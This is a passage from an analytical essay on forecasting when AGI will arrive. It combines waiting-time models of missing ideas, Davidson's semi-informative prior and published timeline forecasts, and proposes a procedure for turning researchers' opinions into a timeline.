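The formula depends only on *r* multiplied by *t*, so doubling the rate has the same effect as doubling the time. The chance of finding every missing idea within ten years at the original rate is therefore also 74%. Someone who is certain that at least one idea is missing, but keeps the other weights in the same proportions, would give a 41% chance for five years instead of 53%. In this example, whether any ideas are missing matters less than how many are missing and how fast people find them.

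Searching for all the ideas at once helps only if they don't depend on each other and there are enough researchers to run every search at full speed. In an earlier essay, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Tsvi doubts that the recent growth in AI research helps much, because many of the new researchers think alike and work on variations of existing ideas, and because adding people barely speeds up insights that each depend on the one before.

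Tsvi has "almost no idea" how much more understanding AGI needs, but still puts the odds of AGI at 3 to 10% in the next 10 to 15 years and another 40 to 45% in the 45 years after that, with a median around 2075. Tsvi suggests building a model from a mixture of waiting-time distributions like the ones above, adjusted for how many people do original research. If two ideas are missing and one is found every 34 years on average, the formula gives nearly the same odds, 5% within 12 years and 50% within 57. So Tsvi and someone who expects AGI in a few years could both think two ideas are missing and disagree only about how quickly people will find them.

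In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), the economist Caleb Maresca uses a more elaborate version to study how expectations about AI affect interest rates. Maresca assumes that transformative AI requires an unknown number of breakthroughs of varying difficulty, with one chance of a breakthrough each month. Maresca chose the settings to fit dates that other forecasters had given. That is reasonable for a paper about interest rates, but it means the model can't provide independent evidence for those dates.

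The assumption of a steady rate may be wrong too. If two ideas are missing and finding the first doubles the speed at which people find the second, the chance of finding both within five years rises from 36% to 51%. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) extend this idea with a model in which every idea improves AI by the same factor and better AI finds the next idea sooner. If the feedback is strong enough, progress in the model becomes infinite at a random date. They use the model to study uncertainty, not to make a forecast.

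That uncertainty depends heavily on the size of the ideas. With Li and colleagues' illustrative settings, the standard deviation of the date is 14% of the average wait if each idea improves AI by 10%, 37% if each doubles its ability, and 65% if each improves it tenfold. This is because luck tends to average out over many small ideas. People who think AGI needs one or two great insights should therefore be less sure of their dates than people who expect a hundred small improvements, even if both groups expect the same average wait.

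### Starting from 70 years of failure

In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Tom Davidson tried to estimate the odds of AGI without judging which ideas are missing. He asked what someone should believe if they had been in isolation since 1956, when AI became a field, and had heard only how much effort people had put into it and that AGI hadn't arrived. He calls the answer a semi-informative prior, a starting estimate that uses a little general knowledge and can be changed by more specific evidence.

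His method generalises a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After *n* failures and no successes, Laplace's rule gives the next attempt a chance of 1/(*n* + 2), as if people had also seen one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) points out that this would have been absurdly optimistic in 1956, when it implied a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten. Davidson replaces the initial 50% with a much smaller first-year chance, 1/*N*. After *n* years of failure, the chance for the next year is

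1 / (*N* + *n*/*v*)

where a larger *v* makes the estimate fall more slowly. Davidson mostly sets *v* to 1. His central value for the first-year chance is 1/300, which he chose after considering how often researchers achieve ambitious goals, how often a technology transforms work and how long famous mathematical conjectures take to resolve.

If we count 70 failed years since 1956, the chance for the next year is 1/370. The chance of ten more failures is

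369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379 = 369/379

because the numbers in between cancel. That leaves a chance of 10/379, or 2.6%, that AGI arrives within ten years.

Seventy years of failure have only reduced the annual chance of success from 1/300 to 1/370, so the low estimate comes mostly from the first-year chance Davidson chose. A first-year chance of 1/100 would give a 5.6% chance of success over the next ten years, and 1/1,000 would give 0.9%. Davidson considers that whole range reasonable and describes the arguments for his choice of 1/300 as fairly weak.

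He also tried counting effort instead of years. In one version, each 1% increase in the computing power used in the largest training run counts as another attempt. This raised his estimated chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to about 15%, because he expected computing power to grow quickly. He combined several versions into a central estimate of 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

Computing power has probably grown faster than he allowed for. The lower of his two assumptions implied that it would grow about 2,000-fold from GPT-3 in 2020 to 2036. If the largest training runs have grown fivefold a year since GPT-3, the rate given in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they are already about 16,000 times as large. But the extra attempts have also failed to produce AGI, so they don't necessarily raise the estimate.

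### Why 74% and 2.6%?

The illustrative example gives a 74% chance of finding every missing idea within ten years, while Davidson's method gives a 2.6% chance of AGI. The difference comes from the assumptions rather than the mathematics. With one missing idea, the waiting-time formula would also give 2.6% if such ideas were found about once every 370 years. The example assumes one every four years. It also assumes a 20% chance that nothing is missing, which is already far above 2.6%.

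The two calculations use different information. The weights in the example represent the opinion of someone who has looked at current AI and judged it to be a few ideas short of AGI. Davidson deliberately left such opinions out. Someone using the same weights and rate in 1956 would have given a 53% chance of finding all the missing ideas by 1961, so anyone who uses them now has to explain why the field is closer than it was then. They could point to the many ideas found since 1956, but researchers in earlier decades could have made the same argument.

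Davidson's method ignores everything that has happened in AI except that AGI hasn't arrived. In 2021 he thought this made its estimates of the chance of AGI in the short term too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. Those estimates are probably too low now, because the method leaves out that AI has proved famous conjectures and does some of the work of AI research.

Davidson's estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 rose slightly when he assumed that AGI required several separate achievements. Holding the chance of AGI within the first 100 years fixed, he got 4.2% with one achievement, 5.4% with two and 6.9% with 100. Requiring more achievements makes success in the early decades less likely, which leaves more of the fixed probability for later decades. Someone who knows only that AGI hasn't arrived can't tell whether one step remains or 50, so the number of missing ideas lowers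 the odds only if we have some evidence about how many are left.

Most AI researchers do have such evidence, so a semi-informative prior is a poor substitute for their judgment. The prior still deserves a small weight, in case AGI is further away than it seems. Giving it 10% and the illustrative example 90% would reduce the ten-year chance of AGI from 74% to 67%.

### A procedure for combining opinions and evidence

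A forecaster could use these pieces to turn researchers' opinions into a timeline, though critics may say that this only gives guesswork a false precision. *AI 2027*'s forecasters had to correct several mistakes that outsiders found in their original model. With one forecaster's inputs, the corrections and a few other improvements moved the median date for a superhuman programmer from August 2027 to November 2029. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, they reply that people can't avoid decisions that depend on the date. For example, someone who spends years and a lot of money on law school is betting that AI won't soon do a lawyer's job. The forecasters think a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. That seems right as long as readers can see which numbers are guesses. Critics could find the mistakes only because the model was public.

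**A timeline needs a defined milestone**, because the number of missing ideas depends on the goal. AI that can replace AI researchers may need fewer new ideas than AI that can learn any job as a person does. But a precise definition can miss what people care about, since AI could transform the economy or become dangerous before it meets the definition. Forecasters' judgments may also be too vague for precision to matter. Davidson says his own were too vague to change much if the definition of AGI became slightly easier or harder to meet. Forecasting two or three clearly different milestones is probably more useful than perfecting the wording of one.

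**Forecasters should ask researchers separately how many ideas are missing and how often one is found.** If researchers give only a date, nobody can tell whether they disagree about what is missing or about how long it takes to find. But ideas have no standard size, so Altman and Hassabis may count much the same work differently. Twenty ideas would take 80 years on average at one every four years, but four years at five a year. Each person therefore has to answer both questions with the same size of idea in mind, and a forecaster shouldn't combine one person's number with another's rate.

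Li and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as one idea is a modelling choice. They show that if an "idea" is really several discoveries in a row, the wait for it is no longer memoryless.

The rate is also hard to estimate. Adding reasoning models to the two large changes that Gundlach and colleagues identified makes three between 2012 and 2024, or one every four years. But with only three events, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one every 19 years to one every 1.4 years. Across that range, the example's five-year chance varies from 28% to 86%. The rate could also change. One commenter on *A Bear Case* expects growth in spending on AI to end around 2030, and therefore thinks a transformative advance is more likely before then than after. AI's growing role in research could raise the rate instead.

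**A timeline should preserve researchers' disagreement.** Suppose one researcher is sure that nothing is missing and another is sure that four ideas are. If researchers find one idea every four years on average, the first view gives a 100% chance that the search will be over within five years and the second gives 4%, for an average of 52%. A compromise of two missing ideas would give 36%. Over 20 years, the average is 87% and the compromise gives 96%. The compromise therefore makes both a very short and a very long wait look less likely than the two opinions imply.

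*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that a broad range of dates is plausible because existing forecasts vary. It concludes that developers need safety measures ready to put in place at any time. One objection is that some of the variation comes from people who haven't thought much about the question, and a simple average counts their forecasts as much as anyone else's. Giving better forecasters more weight would help, but nobody has a track record of predicting when the last missing idea will arrive.

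**A timeline should allow for errors that researchers share.** Averaging reduces only the errors that differ from person to person. If each researcher's date has a personal error with a standard deviation of ten years and a shared error of the same size, one researcher's total error has a standard deviation of about 14 years. Averaging the dates of 100 researchers reduces that to about ten years, and asking 10,000 more would hardly reduce it further.

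Forecasters in this field often make the same errors. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters, AI experts and the general public had all underestimated progress over the previous 18 months. The leaders of AI companies were the main exception, and they were slightly too optimistic. Forecasting models may not provide much independent evidence either, since *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says that the field has few independent models and that single teams or individuals typically produce the influential ones.

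One way to allow for this is to make the rate uncertain for all the ideas at once. If the true rate is equally likely to be double or half the assumed one, the example's five-year chance barely changes, from 53% to 56%, but the chance that the search lasts more than 20 years nearly doubles, from 7% to 13%. Nobody knows how large this allowance should be, and a large enough one would make the forecast useless. Correcting only for the latest error is also risky. Most people have recently expected slower progress than occurred, but making every date earlier would be a mistake if the next idea turned out to be unusually hard.

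**Building and testing take more time.** The formula gives the time until people find the ideas, but developers then have to turn them into a working system. Even if no idea is missing, they may need a bigger training run or better data. Adding two years for this reduces the example's five-year chance from 53% to 41%. The two years are a guess, and a fixed delay may be too pessimistic, because developers can build parts of a system while they look for the missing ideas, and AI can help with both. But a new way for AI to learn on the job could take years to test properly.

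Delays matter even more if AI is speeding up its own development. Li and colleagues show that, in their model, any fixed delay before improvements feed back into research keeps progress from becoming infinite, although progress can still accelerate enormously.

A timeline should be updated as new evidence arrives. Suppose five years pass in the illustrative example, and we learn only that the search isn't over. That rules out the possibility that nothing was missing, and the weights on one, two and four missing ideas become 18%, 41% and 41%. The chance of finishing in the following five years is then 44%, compared with 53% at the start. News about particular ideas would be more informative. For instance, a convincing demonstration that a model can learn a job over several months should lower most people's estimates of how many ideas are left.

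Forecasters can easily count the same evidence twice. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain why Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. They added several new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, to METR's trend and concluded that it was rising faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo also reduced the length of the tasks such an AI would need to handle from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. One model's performance therefore moved the forecast in two ways. That is legitimate if using the model taught Kokotajlo something that its test results didn't show, but it's hard to be sure that it did.

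More varied evidence can help. In August, Lifland and colleagues added methods based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their programmers, partly because nobody knew what length of task would be enough. In November, they tried fitting their main model to an estimate of how much AI was speeding up research in May, as well as to METR's latest estimate. This moved the predicted dates later, because AI's contribution had grown more slowly between the two estimates than the model usually assumed.

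It can take a long time to learn whether ideas are arriving faster. Li and colleagues calculate how many ideas an observer would need to see to distinguish an accelerating stream from a steady one with a 5% chance of error. With their illustrative settings, the observer would need about 29 ideas if each improves AI by 10%, for a combined 16-fold improvement. If each idea doubles AI's ability, the observer would need only about eight, but AI would by then be 256 times as capable. The calculation assumes that the observer sees every idea as it arrives and already knows the original rate.
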